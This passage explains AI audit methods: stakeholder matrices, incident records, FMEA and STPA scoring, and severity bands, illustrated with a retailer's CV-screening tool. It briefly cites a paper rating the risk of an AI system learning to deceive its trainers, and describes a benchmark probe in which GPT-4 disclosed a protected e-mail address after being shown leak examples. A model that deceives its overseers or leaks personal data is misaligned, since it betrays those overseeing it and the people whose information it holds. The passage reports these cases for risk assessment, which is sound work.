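| The shop chain | Yellow: it loses good managers | Yellow: complaints | Yellow: legal exposure | Green: lower costs |

The chain bought the software because of the issue in the last column, which is also a worry for the two groups at the top. The matrix has no colour for "unknown". The auditor has no evidence about applicants with disabilities, and colouring that cell green or leaving it blank would hide the gap.

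The next step is to turn the important cells into tests. The slides in California State Assembly's *Algorithm Audits* (2025) list this as the last of four steps: identify the groups, ask for their concerns, set priorities with colours, then develop statistical tests and remedies for the main risks. The concern in the top-left cell, that the tool is unfair to women, is too vague to test. ORCAA would compare equally qualified women and men, which requires first agreeing on which factors legitimately make someone qualified. It also wants a limit that triggers action. Colorado's draft rules for life insurers, which ORCAA helped with, require further testing if a difference in approval rates is statistically significant and exceeds five percentage points. With the same limit, the test for this cell would be whether, among applicants with the same retail experience, women pass less often than men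 by a statistically significant difference of more than five percentage points.

The choice of legitimate factors can decide the answer. Suppose that the 100 women and 100 men have the same retail experience, that 46 of the women and 10 of the men have had career breaks, and that the tool rejects every CV with a break. Among those without breaks, the pass rates are:

women: 30 ÷ 54 = 56%

men: 50 ÷ 90 = 56%

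If the chain persuades the auditor that an unbroken work history is a legitimate requirement, the test compares only people with similar histories and finds no gap. If the auditor rejects that argument, the gap is 20 points, four times the limit. ORCAA describes the same problem in mortgage lending, where credit scores explain part of the racial gap in refusals but themselves reflect past discrimination in housing. It regards the choice of which factors are legitimate as a question of ethics and policy that statistics can't settle. An auditor should therefore record who decided that a factor was legitimate, and why.

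The matrix's results depend heavily on who gets a row. ORCAA sketches a matrix for Tessa, a chatbot that the US National Eating Disorders Association took offline in May 2023 after it gave harmful diet advice. The rows are website visitors, visitors with eating disorders, the association, the chatbot's developer, and practitioners who treat these disorders. One of the two red cells is toxic advice to people with eating disorders, and ORCAA concludes that an audit could have prevented the failure. That may be true, but ORCAA made the sketch after the failure was public and without interviewing anyone. The sketch also has no row for the five paid helpline employees whom the association laid off when it brought in Tessa, and their job losses appear only as an efficiency gain for the association.

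### Consulting people and looking up incidents

Members of the public seem to raise different harms than experts do. A survey in *Ethical Concern Identification in NLP* (2024) found that laypeople's concerns about language technology differed from those that professionals usually flag. In *Particip-AI* (2024), researchers asked members of the public to imagine uses of AI and what could go wrong. For misuse and unintended consequences, 35.3% mentioned social and psychological effects and 32.5% mentioned economic ones. For a system that works badly, economic effects were the most common theme, at 33.6%. A bias test wouldn't detect most of the social and psychological effects.

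But people can only report what they notice or imagine. A woman the chain rejects may never learn that software read her CV, let alone that it marked her down for a career break. ORCAA admits that finding a representative for every perspective isn't feasible, and that some groups become apparent only later.

It's also easy to consult the wrong people. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) found that most publicly reported incidents harmed people who weren't deliberately interacting with the system. Harms to autonomy, the most common type, fell on someone other than the end user in all but one case. *AI Harmonics* (2025) seems to contradict this. In its incident data, users and vulnerable groups suffered most of the harms, and users suffered more harms to autonomy than any other group. The findings may differ partly because the first study covers only generative AI,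 which one person can use to make a fake image of another. The word "user" is also ambiguous. The CV tool's user could be the recruiter who receives the scores or the applicant who uploads a CV, and a vendor that surveys its "users" will probably ask the recruiters.

If assessors can't reach everyone, software can help them think of some harms. *Farsight* (2024) describes a tool that uses a language model to show people designing AI applications possible uses, affected groups and harms. After using it, some participants thought more broadly when they listed harms on their own. The paper still suggests recruiting people from the affected communities, partly because its expert raters often disagreed.

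Incident records provide evidence that a harm is more than speculation. The best known, the AI Incident Database, collects public reports of harm and near-harm. Hoffmann and Frase found that over 99% of its reports were in English. They think it favours newsworthy events and misses problems that developers catch before launch. It would probably include a chatbot that insults a celebrity, for example, but might miss a thousand unexplained rejections.

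Providers' own monitoring misses some harms. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. They add that some harms with diffuse effects come to light only if the people affected report them. The AI Incident Database includes near-harm, but the EU AI Act's definition of a "serious incident" doesn't, so a search of official reports alone would miss it. Searching the database by type of harm is also unreliable, because nobody has applied a single taxonomy to all of it.

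### Comparing the lists

*The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct comparison of lists by different groups. It takes the risks that developers mentioned in about 460,000 model cards from the model-sharing platform Hugging Face and compares them with the 967 risks then in the MIT repository, which represent researchers' views, and with 869 recorded incidents.

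| Type of risk or harm | Developers' mentions | Researchers' list | Recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | under 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Overreliance and loss of agency | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |

Developers mostly mentioned discrimination and toxicity (44% of mentions) and technical failures and limitations (37%). Both are serious concerns, since they made up 27% and 24% of incidents. But developers rarely mentioned fraud and manipulation, which depend on how people use a model. In the chain's case, the vendor might test the tool for bias but never consider that applicants could add invisible keywords to their CVs and take interviews from honest applicants.

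Rao and colleagues think that researchers are right to look beyond reported incidents, because social and economic harms develop slowly and seldom make the news, so the incident column isn't a standard the other two should have matched. In the developers' column, only 14% of the cards had a section on risks, and about 85% of those sections contained nothing substantive. The percentages also count copied text every time it appears, so they reflect which boilerplate is popular as much as what developers think. A language model did the sorting, and its labels matched the repository's human labels 83% of the time. None of the three lists comes from users or affected communities.

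A group can catch problems that one person misses, as a smaller example from medicine shows. In *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment*, a facilitator at a UK centre listed 34 ways that lung radiotherapy could go wrong. A meeting of staff from several disciplines removed two and added four, or one in nine of the final 36, even though the facilitator knew the field and the procedure was routine. One person assessing a new AI product alone would probably miss more.

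### When is the list complete enough?

No auditor can show that a list is complete, and the number of entries is a poor guide, since an assessor can split one harm into five. But an auditor can check whether the auditee searched properly. For the chain, reasonable audit criteria would be that:

- every subdomain of a named taxonomy has either an entry or a written reason for leaving it out;
- every group whose CVs the tool scores has had someone to speak for it, and the records show what became of each concern;
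- every harm on record for similar hiring tools is on the list, or the chain has explained why it doesn't apply;
- the chain has set a date for revising the list, and will reopen it sooner if a new complaint doesn't fit any entry.

The chain's current list fails the second criterion because nobody has spoken to applicants with disabilities. An auditor could tell that it fails without knowing what those applicants would have said.

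The auditor can also write a list independently, before reading the chain's. Potts, Anderson and colleagues (2014), in *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods*, used a similar design in health care, comparing the risks that two methods identified at a clinic with each other and with risks identified in retrospect. The overlap between two lists even allows a rough estimate of what both missed, by the method that ecologists use to count animals. Suppose the chain lists 20 harms, the auditor lists 15, and 10 are on both. The auditor found half of the chain's harms, so perhaps the auditor's 15 are also half of all the harms there are:

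estimated total = 20 × 15 ÷ 10 = 30

Together the two lists contain 25 different harms, which suggests that about five are still missing. This estimate assumes that the lists are independent and that every harm is equally easy to find. But both parties will think of the obvious harms and overlook the obscure ones, so the true total is probably higher. If both parties worked from the same taxonomy, their lists could be nearly identical and still leave out the same people.

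## How is a potential harm given a score?

Once the shop chain has a list of harms, it has to decide which ones to deal with first. Most schemes rate each harm on a few scales and combine the ratings into one score or level. The way assessors combine the ratings can mislead as badly as the ratings themselves, though readers tend to argue only about the ratings. For example, one common formula can give the same score to a harm that keeps someone out of work for years and a harm that takes up someone's evening.

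### What assessors rate

Nearly every scheme rates severity and likelihood, and some split these into smaller parts. The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a US policy group, and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory wrote one of the more detailed schemes, the *Framework for Identifying Highly Consequential AI Use Cases*, to help regulators decide which uses of AI need their attention. In it, severity has four factors: how acute the harm is, how widely it spreads, whether it falls disproportionately on some people, and how long it lasts. Duration also covers reversibility, including how hard it is to appeal a decision or recover from it. Likelihood also has four factors: probability, frequency, how hard it is to notice a failure in time, and whether people can opt out.

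It is usually better to score the number of people harmed separately from severity. If 20 in 100 women miss out on an interview, a hiring round with 100 female applicants harms 20 of them and a round with 5,000 harms 1,000, but each woman harmed loses the same amount. ORCAA's "severity" colours combine the two, so a red cell doesn't show how badly anyone would be hurt.

Some definitions of "severity" are even further from the word's ordinary meaning. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes an AI developer that scores each hazard from 1 to 64 by multiplying likelihood, severity and observability. The developer calculates severity by adding the hazard's duration to its speed of onset. The sum doesn't measure how much anyone suffers, so the sudden, permanent loss of a username could get as high a severity score as the sudden, permanent loss of someone's sight. The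 evaluation instead criticizes the developer for not explaining how it arrives at the component scores, and gives it 0% for defining its method precisely.

### A severity scale with descriptions

A rating of 3 out of 5 means little unless the scale defines a 3. *Use of failure mode and effects analysis for risk analysis* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2025) contains such a scale, written for a Beijing hospital whose pharmacists handle drugs for clinical trials. The table paraphrases it next to a ten-point scale that the shop chain could use.

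| Pharmacy's score | Meaning in the pharmacy | Chain's score | Meaning for an applicant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Negligible effect on the participant or on drug management | 1–2 | An annoyance that passes the same day |
| 2 | Errors in records that staff can check against other documents | 3–4 | Lost hours or small costs that the applicant can put right within days |
| 3 | A possible breach of rules, with no effect on safety or trial data | 5–6 | Loss of income or opportunity lasting months |
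| 4 | A serious error that makes the data less reliable but doesn't affect safety | 7–8 | A loss lasting about a year |
| 5 | The participant may have no medicine, take the wrong one or be unsafe | 9–10 | A loss that lasts for years or never ends |

Two assessors using the chain's scale could still disagree about a harm, but their disagreement would be about how long the loss lasts, which they can investigate. The order of the levels is also a value judgment. The pharmacists ranked unreliable data below any threat to a participant, but someone worried about future patients taking a drug approved on bad data might swap the top two levels.

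The pharmacy's other scales vary in quality. On the occurrence scale, a 2 means the error happens one to three times a year and a 5 means it happens at least once a week. On the detection scale, a 2 means staff would find the error very easily in routine checks, and a 3 means they would very likely find it. Raters probably couldn't reliably tell those two apart.

Descriptions can also be concrete but measure the safeguards instead of the harm. For lost opportunities such as jobs, SCSP suggests a 5 if nobody has dealt with bias at any stage, and a 1 if the developers have adequately dealt with it. A carefully tested tool that allocates emergency housing would therefore get a 1, and an untested one that advertises shop jobs would get a 5, although losing a place to sleep is worse than missing an advertisement. SCSP leaves users to account for the importance of what is at stake through the weights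 they give each category. A score of 1 also hides how bad the harm would be if the safeguards failed.

### The severity-by-likelihood grid

The simplest way to combine two ratings is to look them up in a grid. *Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols* (2026) uses one with three levels on each side, where 1 is low and 3 is high:

| | Low likelihood (1) | Medium likelihood (2) | High likelihood (3) |
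|---|---|---|---|
| **High severity (3)** | 3: medium risk | 6: high risk | 9: high risk |
| **Medium severity (2)** | 2: low risk | 4: medium risk | 6: high risk |
| **Low severity (1)** | 1: low risk | 2: low risk | 3: medium risk |

The chain's entry on career breaks has medium severity and high likelihood, so it starts as a high risk. Once a recruiter rereads the rejected CVs, the likelihood falls to medium, and so does the risk.

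The numbers in the cells are only labels for looking up the risk level, so a grid's designers can set each cell's level by judgment. In the current grid, a rare catastrophe and a frequent nuisance are both medium risks. If the chain disagrees, it can mark the top-left cell "high" without needing a formula to justify the change.

A grid still needs a likelihood, which the safety engineer Nancy Leveson considers the weakest part of the exercise. In *Improving the Standard Risk Matrix using STPA*, she argues that nobody can predict likelihood accurately, because records describe past systems and people usually build a new system to do something different. The chain's figure of 8 in 100 women after rereading came from a trial, and it may not hold in December, when the recruiters have three times as many CVs to read.

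### Failure mode and effects analysis

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), which Raji and colleagues recommend for internal audits, adds a third rating for detection. It began as a US military procedure in 1949, and Ford brought it to the car industry in the 1970s, according to *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* (2022). There is also a version for fairness audits, FMEA-AI, which *CORTEX* (2025) mentions. Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022), in *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, describe seven steps, which the chain could follow like this:

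1. List what the system has to do. The CV tool has to send qualified applicants to a recruiter.
2. List how each function could fail. The tool rejects a qualified woman.
3. Describe the effect and rate its severity from 1 to 10. She may lose months of pay, so the chain gives it a 5.
4. Find the cause and rate its occurrence from 1 to 10. The tool marks down career breaks, which affects about 20 women in 100. The chain gives it a 10.
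5. List the controls that might catch the failure and rate detection from 1 to 10, where 10 is the hardest to detect. Nobody reads rejected CVs, so this is also a 10.
6. Multiply the three ratings to get the risk priority number: 5 × 10 × 10 = 500, out of a possible 1,000.
7. Choose actions, starting with the failures that have the highest numbers.

The detection rating normally rises with the chance that a failure goes undetected, as in *Fuzzy Risk Evaluation in Failure Mode and Effects Analysis*. Rismani and colleagues word the scale in reverse, so that 10 means most likely to be detected, which would put easily caught failures at the top of the list.

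Scales borrowed from another field can also hide a safeguard's effect. *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications* (2022) gives its top occurrence score to failures that happen more than 5% of the time, and its top detection score to those with more than a 20% chance of going unnoticed. Suppose the chain uses these scales and then has its recruiter reread CVs with career breaks, which restores 12 of the 20 women. The other 8, or 40% of the failures, still go unnoticed, so the detection score stays at 10 and the risk priority number stays at 500.

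A scale fitted to the chain's own range would work better, with 10 meaning that nobody catches the failure and 5 meaning that staff catch roughly half. On that scale, the rereading halves the number to 250. Lowering the occurrence rating as well, because only 8 women in 100 now miss an interview, would count the same 12 women twice. Emert, Vallhagen Dahlgren and colleagues (2026) note in *PTCOG Treatment Efficiency Subcommittee Risk Assessment Report on Patient-Specific Quality Assurance*, a white paper on proton therapy for cancer, that teams often struggle to separate occurrence from detection, because they disagree about when someone has caught an error "in time".

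### Two harms that both score 90

Now suppose the chain rates two other harms from its list.

| Harm | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Risk priority number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every large shop in town uses the same tool, so an applicant it wrongly rejects stays out of work for years | 9 | 2 | 5 | 90 |
| The tool misreads a CV from abroad, so the applicant spends an evening rewriting it | 3 | 6 | 5 | 90 |

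Nobody would seriously call these equal. To see what went wrong, suppose that an occurrence of 2 stands for 2 applicants in 10,000 and a 6 stands for 50 in 10,000. Suppose also that the first harm costs someone two years of full-time work, about 3,400 hours, and the second costs three hours. Among 10,000 applicants, before anyone catches a mistake:

years out of work: 2 × 3,400 = 6,800 hours lost

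rewritten CVs: 50 × 3 = 150 hours lost

Hours are a crude measure and leave out what long unemployment does to a person, but by that measure the first harm is about 45 times as large. The formula does not reflect this because it counts a severity of 9 as three times a severity of 3, when the loss is more than 1,100 times as large. It also counts an occurrence of 6 as three times an occurrence of 2, when the harm is 25 times as common. These errors are in opposite directions, but there is no reason to expect them to cancel.

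The problem arises because the ratings are ordinal, meaning that they put harms in order without specifying how far apart they are. The chain could have called its second-highest severity level 8 or 10 without changing its description or its place in the order. The years out of work would score 80 with an 8, ranking below the rewritten CVs, but 100 with a 10, ranking above them. Because the ranking depends on this arbitrary choice, it is weak evidence of which harm is worse.

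Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, set out four related objections from earlier work by Bowles:

- The scores have large gaps. Only 120 of the numbers from 1 to 1,000 can occur, and the highest possible score below 1,000 is 900.
- Many different combinations give the same score. For example, 24 combinations of ratings give 60.
- The effect of a small change depends on the other ratings. Both 3 × 8 × 8 and 8 × 3 × 8 give 192, but adding one point to the severity raises the first to 256 and the second to only 216.
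- Comparing scores requires some exchange rate between the scales, such as how much extra severity is worth one point less of occurrence. The formula assumes a rate without anyone having chosen it.

Averaging has the same weakness. If two assessors rate a harm 3 and 9, an average of 6 makes sense only if a 6 is halfway in severity between a 3, such as a lost evening, and a 9, such as a lost career. With more assessors, a median is safer because it uses only the order of the ratings. Zhang and colleagues took the median of their five team members' ratings on each scale, though they then multiplied the medians.

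Shebl and colleagues also compared FMEA scores with hospital records. Two teams at English hospitals had analysed the use of two antibiotics, and the researchers found 22 relevant incidents involving these drugs over three years. Nine were of types that neither team had listed, including seven missed doses. For the rest, there was little relationship between how often staff reported a failure and how often the teams expected it. The comparison doesn't support the scores, but staff don't report every mistake, so the teams' estimates may have been more accurate than the database.

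Emert and colleagues accept most of these criticisms but still defend a limited use of the risk priority number. They think it can compare safeguards within one workflow if the same scales apply throughout and nobody reads the score as a probability or compares it with another clinic's. They scored 44 possible failures in proton therapy, first with no checks on each patient's plan and then with each of three checking methods. Checking the machine's log files cut the total score by 40.3%, taking measurements by 34.7%, and recalculating the dose by 8.5%. Given the problem with labels, it seems reasonable to give more weight to the large gap between recalculation and the other two methods than to the small gap between log files and measurements. By the same reasoning, the chain could treat its drop from 500 to 250 as a sign that rereading helps, but shouldn't claim to have halved the risk.

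### Getting around the arithmetic

The easiest way to keep a low total from hiding a grave harm is a severity override, a rule that sends any sufficiently grave harm for review whatever its total. Zhang and colleagues treated every failure with the top severity score of 5 as high-risk. This included the lowest-scoring of their 44 failures, a pharmacist not noticing that a drug shipment had no temperature monitor. It scored 5 for severity and 1 on each of the other two scales, which multiply to a total of 5 out of 125. The override added two failures to the 29 that qualified on their totals. However, a rule that labels 31 of 44 failures high-risk doesn't do much to set priorities.

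Some assessors apply an override without saying so. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) describes an AI system that learns to deceive the people training it. The paper rates the severity as catastrophic and the occurrence as low but not zero, and concludes that the "extreme" combined score justifies a large investment in reducing the risk. The conclusion may well be right, but multiplying the two ratings doesn't produce an extreme score. On ten-point scales, a severity of 10 and an occurrence of 1 give 10 out of 100, the same as a trivial harm that happens constantly. An assessor who thinks catastrophes deserve priority even when unlikely should write that down as a rule.

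Another option is to change the formula. *Optimizing Ethical Risk Reduction for Medical Intelligent Systems with Constraint Programming* (2025) compares three ways of combining likelihood and severity, one of which gives severity more weight. Squaring the severity, for instance, would separate the chain's two harms, with scores of 810 (9² × 2 × 5) and 270 (3² × 6 × 5). This fits most people's intuitions better, but it still treats the labels as quantities, and someone has to justify squaring rather than cubing.

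The assessor can also report each harm's profile, such as 9-2-5 or 3-6-5, instead of a total. Profiles allow some rankings without arithmetic. With the recruiter's rereading in place, the missed interview has the profile 5-10-5. It is worse than the misread CV on severity and occurrence and equal on detection, so it ranks higher however the chain labels its levels. The missed interview and the years out of work are each worse than the other on at least one scale, so a person has to decide which ranks higher and give a reason. This is slower than sorting a spreadsheet, and with a hundred harms many pairs will need a decision, but ranking by the multiplied total involves the same decisions and hides them.

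### Adding up the factors

SCSP and Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory offer another formula for regulators who want numbers. The user scores each of the eight factors from 1 to 5, adds the four severity scores and divides the sum by 20, the maximum. The user then does the same for likelihood and multiplies the two results. The table applies this formula to the chain's two harms, with illustrative scores.

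| Factor | Years out of work | Rewritten CV |
|---|---|---|
| How acute | 5 | 1 |
| How widespread | 1 | 3 |
| Disproportionate | 4 | 5 |
| Duration | 5 | 1 |
| **Severity** | 15 ÷ 20 = 0.75 | 10 ÷ 20 = 0.50 |
| Probability | 1 | 5 |
| Frequency | 1 | 4 |
| Hard to detect | 3 | 3 |
| Hard to opt out | 5 | 4 |
| **Likelihood** | 10 ÷ 20 = 0.50 | 16 ÷ 20 = 0.80 |
| **Magnitude** | 0.75 × 0.50 = 0.375 | 0.50 × 0.80 = 0.40 |

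The lost evening scores slightly higher. Because the factors are added, a high score on one can make up for a low score on another, so a nuisance becomes more severe simply because it falls mostly on immigrants. The first harm affects only 2 applicants in 10,000 but gets a likelihood score of 0.50, largely because nobody can opt out of it, so that score can't be read as a 50% chance.

The user can then average the magnitudes of all the harms in a category, such as physical injury or lost opportunities. This creates a bad incentive, because a more complete list of harms can make the system look safer. If a category contains one harm with a magnitude of 0.60 and the assessor adds three minor harms at 0.10 each, the average falls to about 0.23. Weights, which the framework suggests for reflecting a sector's priorities, can reduce this effect, but the user has to choose and defend them.

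The framework acknowledges some of these limits. It warns that a score of 4 isn't exactly twice a score of 2, although its formulas treat it that way. It also allows a single harm to be enough to make a use of AI "highly consequential", which amounts to an override. The framework seems adequate for its original purpose of deciding which systems deserve a closer look, but weaker for ranking harms within an audit.

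### Ranking by who was hurt

*AI Harmonics* uses only ranks, which is meant to avoid the problem. Its data are 816 annotations of incidents from AIAAC, a public repository of AI incidents and controversies. Experts recorded the type of harm each incident involved and which of nine groups it affected. The method ranks the groups by severity, from artists and content creators (1) through workers (5), users (6) and vulnerable groups (7) to the general public (9).

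For each type of harm, the method lines the groups up from the lowest rank to the highest. It draws a curve, ℓ(x), of the rank divided by the number of groups, against the share of annotations that fall on groups up to that rank. The score, AIH, is the area under the curve:

AIH = ∫₀¹ ℓ(x) dx

If straight lines join the points, this simplifies to:

AIH = (average rank − 0.5) ÷ number of groups

Political and economic harms scored highest, at 0.85, which corresponds to an average rank of about 8.15 out of 9. Physical and psychological harms both scored 0.73. Autonomy (0.53) and financial and business harms (0.51) scored lowest.

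The method doesn't really solve the ordinal problem, because its simplified formula averages ranks. That treats the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 8 to 9, just as averaging severity ratings does. AIH also doesn't reliably measure how concentrated harm is, although the paper describes it that way. If every incident of some type affected only artists, the harm could hardly be more concentrated, yet AIH would be at its minimum of about 0.06.

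A bigger concern is that the ranks are assigned to groups of victims regardless of what happened to them, so an artist's death would count as a 1 and a nuisance to the general public as a 9. The paper calls its ranking illustrative and lets users replace it, but the results depend heavily on the order of the groups. The score for political and economic harms can be anywhere from 0.13 to 0.86.

The paper reports that its results are stable. When the researchers swapped neighbouring groups up to five times, the order of the harm types barely changed (the rank correlations were at least 0.97), and the highest and lowest types stayed the same even when they randomly deleted 80% of the annotations. These tests show that small disagreements about the order of the groups and missing data have little effect. They don't address the objection that vulnerable people should rank above the general public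 and the government, and they don't measure how badly anyone was hurt. The method can also use severity ratings of the incidents themselves, which would make more sense for an audit.

### Leaving likelihood out

Leveson's system-theoretic process analysis (STPA) doesn't rate likelihood. FMEA starts from parts that fail, while STPA also looks for situations in which every part works as designed and the whole is still unsafe. According to *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue*, FMEA can't detect complex failures of the whole system. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives practical instructions for the method, and *From Silos to Systems* (2024) adapts it to machine learning and to harms other than death, injury and damage.

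The analysis has four steps. First, the analysts list the losses that matter to the people involved, and the hazards, or system conditions, that could lead to them. As *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) explains, they then invert each hazard to get a constraint the system must satisfy. For the chain, a loss is a qualified applicant missing out on a job. The hazard is that the tool rejects her and nobody finds out, and the constraint is that someone must be able to find and reverse a wrong rejection before the interview slots are filled.

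Second, they draw who controls what and what feedback each controller gets. The chain's recruiters set the pass mark of 60, but they see only the CVs that pass. However careful they are, they can't learn from their own work that the mark is too high for women with career breaks. An FMEA might miss this because nothing has broken.

Third, the analysts ask how harm could result if someone doesn't take each action, takes it wrongly or takes it at the wrong time. A recruiter might not reread a rejected CV at all, might reread it with the tool's low score in view and defer to that score, or might reread it after filling the last interview slot. Fourth, they work out what might cause each of these failures, such as a target for CVs read per hour.

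STPA produces a set of requirements instead of a ranking. This helps an auditor, who can judge whether a requirement such as "recruiters reread rejected CVs before filling the interview slots" has been met. But if the chain can't afford to meet every requirement, it would still need to rate the severity of the losses to decide which to meet first. STPA also takes a lot of expert labour, which is why engineers mainly use it for systems like aircraft.

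Rismani and colleagues asked 30 people at six companies, all of whom manage the ethical and social risks of machine learning, what they thought of the two methods. Each interview lasted about an hour. The interviewer introduced each method in about five minutes, with a car tyre as the example for FMEA and a surgical technique for STPA, then spent ten minutes discussing how it might apply to a system the participant had assessed.

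Participants thought FMEA and STPA would both bring useful structure to work that was often improvised. They liked FMEA's ordered steps, and some already used something similar. But they found it hard to divide a large model into separate functions, and they noticed that FMEA has no systematic way to consider how people interact with the system. They also wanted guidance on whether to rate the effect on the company, the user or society. Many liked that STPA starts with people and what they could lose, though some worried that its diagrams would oversimplify social relationships. STPA would also require more training and more cooperation between teams. One product manager said the methods were "so far from where our engineering culture is at."

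Scoring itself was difficult. One researcher said that some concerns are clearly serious, but that nobody can tell whether they are 10% or 90% likely. This supports Leveson's objection to likelihood ratings, at least for new systems. Participants also doubted that either method would work for a general-purpose model with no defined use. Rismani and colleagues point out that neither method can settle whether a technology should exist. For example, analyzing software that classifies people by gender might make it slightly safer without addressing the objection that this should not be automated at all.

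These were first impressions from people without a background in safety engineering, most of them at large multinational companies. Nobody in the study used either method on a real system, so the study can't show which one finds more harms or whether FMEA's scores rank them sensibly.

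## How does a test result become a severity rating?

An auditor who reports an impact ratio of 0.60 for a shop chain's hiring system, or finds that a chatbot gave away a stranger's e-mail address in half of all attempts, has measured how the system behaves but not yet how bad that behaviour is. The shop chain's applicants care about interviews and wages, and the formula for the ratio includes neither.

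Someone has to decide whose interests a test result threatens and how poor the result must be to count as serious. A relevancy matrix records the decision about interests. To define seriousness, an auditor assigns ranges of measured values, called severity bands, to ratings in advance.

### Linking metrics to people's interests

Brown, Davidovic and Hasan (2021) proposed the relevancy matrix in *The algorithm audit* because they thought technical tests of fairness often ignored the setting in which people use a system. The auditor lists the interests of everyone the system could affect, such as privacy or fair treatment. The auditor also scores the system on metrics such as societal bias, accuracy, explainability and data security. Brown and colleagues suggest 13 metrics, some of which need more judgment than measurement. For each metric and interest, the auditor then asks how much poor performance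 on the metric could threaten the interest.

Their example is software that grades students' essays, with two metrics and two of the students' interests:

| Student's interest | Societal bias | Transparency about data collection and use |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy | Low relevance | High relevance |
| Non-discrimination | High relevance | Medium relevance |

Bias has low relevance to privacy because software that marks poorer students down treats them unfairly but exposes little about them. Privacy depends heavily on whether students know about and agree to what happens to their data. Brown and colleagues give the medium rating because the vendor might use students' data to update the software, which could compound any bias it already has.

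None of these four ratings depends on how well the software performs, so they would be the same even for a perfectly fair grader. This separation lets one team test the software and another fill in the matrix, and an auditor can reuse the matrix for a similar product in the same setting. It also helps auditors notice when an audit counts the same problem twice.

The result for each combination is a pair, the metric score followed by the relevance. If tests show that the software gives poorer students lower marks for equally good essays, its score for societal bias is "low", meaning that it performs badly. The pair is (low, high) for non-discrimination but (low, low) for privacy, so the same test result is urgent for one interest and nearly irrelevant to the other.

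The response to a (low, high) finding depends on the purpose of the audit. A regulator would look for such pairs among the interests it has authority to protect. A company managing its own risks would want a detailed explanation of each pair, hoping to find a fix. Someone deciding whether to invest in the vendor might simply treat the pair as a reason not to invest.

The shop chain's ratio of 0.60 would probably lead to a rating of (low, high) for applicants' interest in a fair chance at a job. Brown and colleagues would also want to know where the pass mark of 60 came from. They discuss a similar case, in which software rejects would-be tenants who score below a cut-off. They advise auditors to find out who justified the cut-off and how, and to test whether small changes to it affect some groups more than others. If many women score between 55 and 60, a slightly lower pass mark could close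 much of the gap.

The matrix leaves out two things that a severity rating needs. It includes relevance but not the severity of the harm, so a biased essay grader and a biased parole tool could both get (low, high) for non-discrimination, even though losing years of freedom is much worse than getting a bad mark. The matrix also doesn't specify how far an impact ratio has to fall before the score becomes "low". Brown and colleagues acknowledge that the scores need standard rubrics but don't supply any. In *Algorithm Auditing Framework*, which announced the article, Brown (2021) called the team's thoughts "very incomplete".

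### From a named risk to a grade

The audit firm Eticas uses severity bands to decide when a test result counts as bad. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026) explains how the firm grades one of the 70 risks on its list, using the example of a language model that leaks personal information.

| Step | Meaning | Privacy example |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | What could go wrong, in general terms | The model leaks personal information |
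| Mechanism | One way in which the risk arises | Disclosure: someone enters personal data into a conversation, and the model later reveals it to another party |
| Probe | A test procedure under a set condition | Ask for an e-mail address after showing the model zero, one or three examples of such a leak |
| Metric | A number that the auditor computes from the results | The share of attempts in which the address appears in the answer |
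| Severity | A rating from 0 to 5, which the auditor reads off the bands | 1, 4 and 5 |
| Grade for the risk | A to E, from the worst severity, with a flag for the pattern | E, "systemic" |
| Grade for the category | A to E, from the worst grade, with an adjustment for how widely concerns spread across the category | E, from this risk alone |

The test results come from *DecodingTrust* (2023), a benchmark of how far people can trust language models. The researchers told GPT-4 to protect personal information, put an e-mail address into the conversation, and then asked for it. They did this 100 times under each condition. The model disclosed the address in 0% of attempts with no examples of a leak, 51% after one example, and 84% after three.

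Eticas's bands assign 0% a severity of 1, for no or trivial concern. They assign 51% a 4, because the model fails most of the time, and 84% a 5, because it offers effectively no protection. The worst severity sets the grade, so the model gets an E. The problem is flagged as "systemic" because two of the three severities are 3 or higher, which means it isn't confined to a single bad result. The other possible flags are "isolated" and "focal".

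Eticas's severity rating partly measures likelihood. Someone whose address leaks is equally badly off whether the model leaks addresses 51% or 84% of the time. The bands reflect how bad a leak is only through their cut-offs, because a designer can start the top band at a lower rate for a type of leak they think is worse. This is a reasonable way to get a single rating from a test. But if the shop chain multiplied a severity from such bands by a separate likelihood rating, it would count the same rate twice.

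### The worst result or the average?

Eticas could have averaged the three results instead:

(0% + 51% + 84%) ÷ 3 = 45%

The 45% average is misleading because the model didn't leak at about that rate under any of the three conditions. It refused when someone simply asked, but leaked in most attempts where someone supplied a few examples. A model that leaked 45% of the time under every condition would have the same average but a different problem, because it would leak to people who weren't trying to trick it.

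Adding more plain requests would also lower the average, just as minor harms lower an averaged harm score, but the worst result would still be 84%.

Averaging over types of information can hide even more. DecodingTrust tested 18 types and found that GPT-4 began to leak some of them, such as e-mail addresses and phone numbers, after one example. If a model leaked e-mail addresses 51% of the time and never leaked the other 17 types, its average would be under 3%. Galdon Clavell and colleagues therefore calculate the rate separately for each type.

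*AILuminate* (2025), a safety benchmark from the organisation MLCommons, bases its main grade on a pooled result but also publishes a grade for each type of hazard. It gives a model 1,000 prompts in each of 12 hazard categories and compares the model's share of unacceptable answers with that of a reference system. Suppose the reference system's share is 1% in every category. A model with a share of 0.5% in eleven categories and 7% in suicide and self-harm would give 125 unacceptable answers to 12,000 prompts, or just over 1%. Its overall grade would be "Good", but its grade for suicide and self-harm would be "Poor", so a buyer choosing a chatbot for teenagers would need to check the category grades as well as the overall one.

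Test results sometimes conflict in ways that a single number cannot express. *KAISEN* (2026) audited clinical risk models on synthetic data. The method that produced better-calibrated risk estimates did not reliably make the models fairer. The paper reported each metric separately because a combined fairness score would have hidden this conflict.

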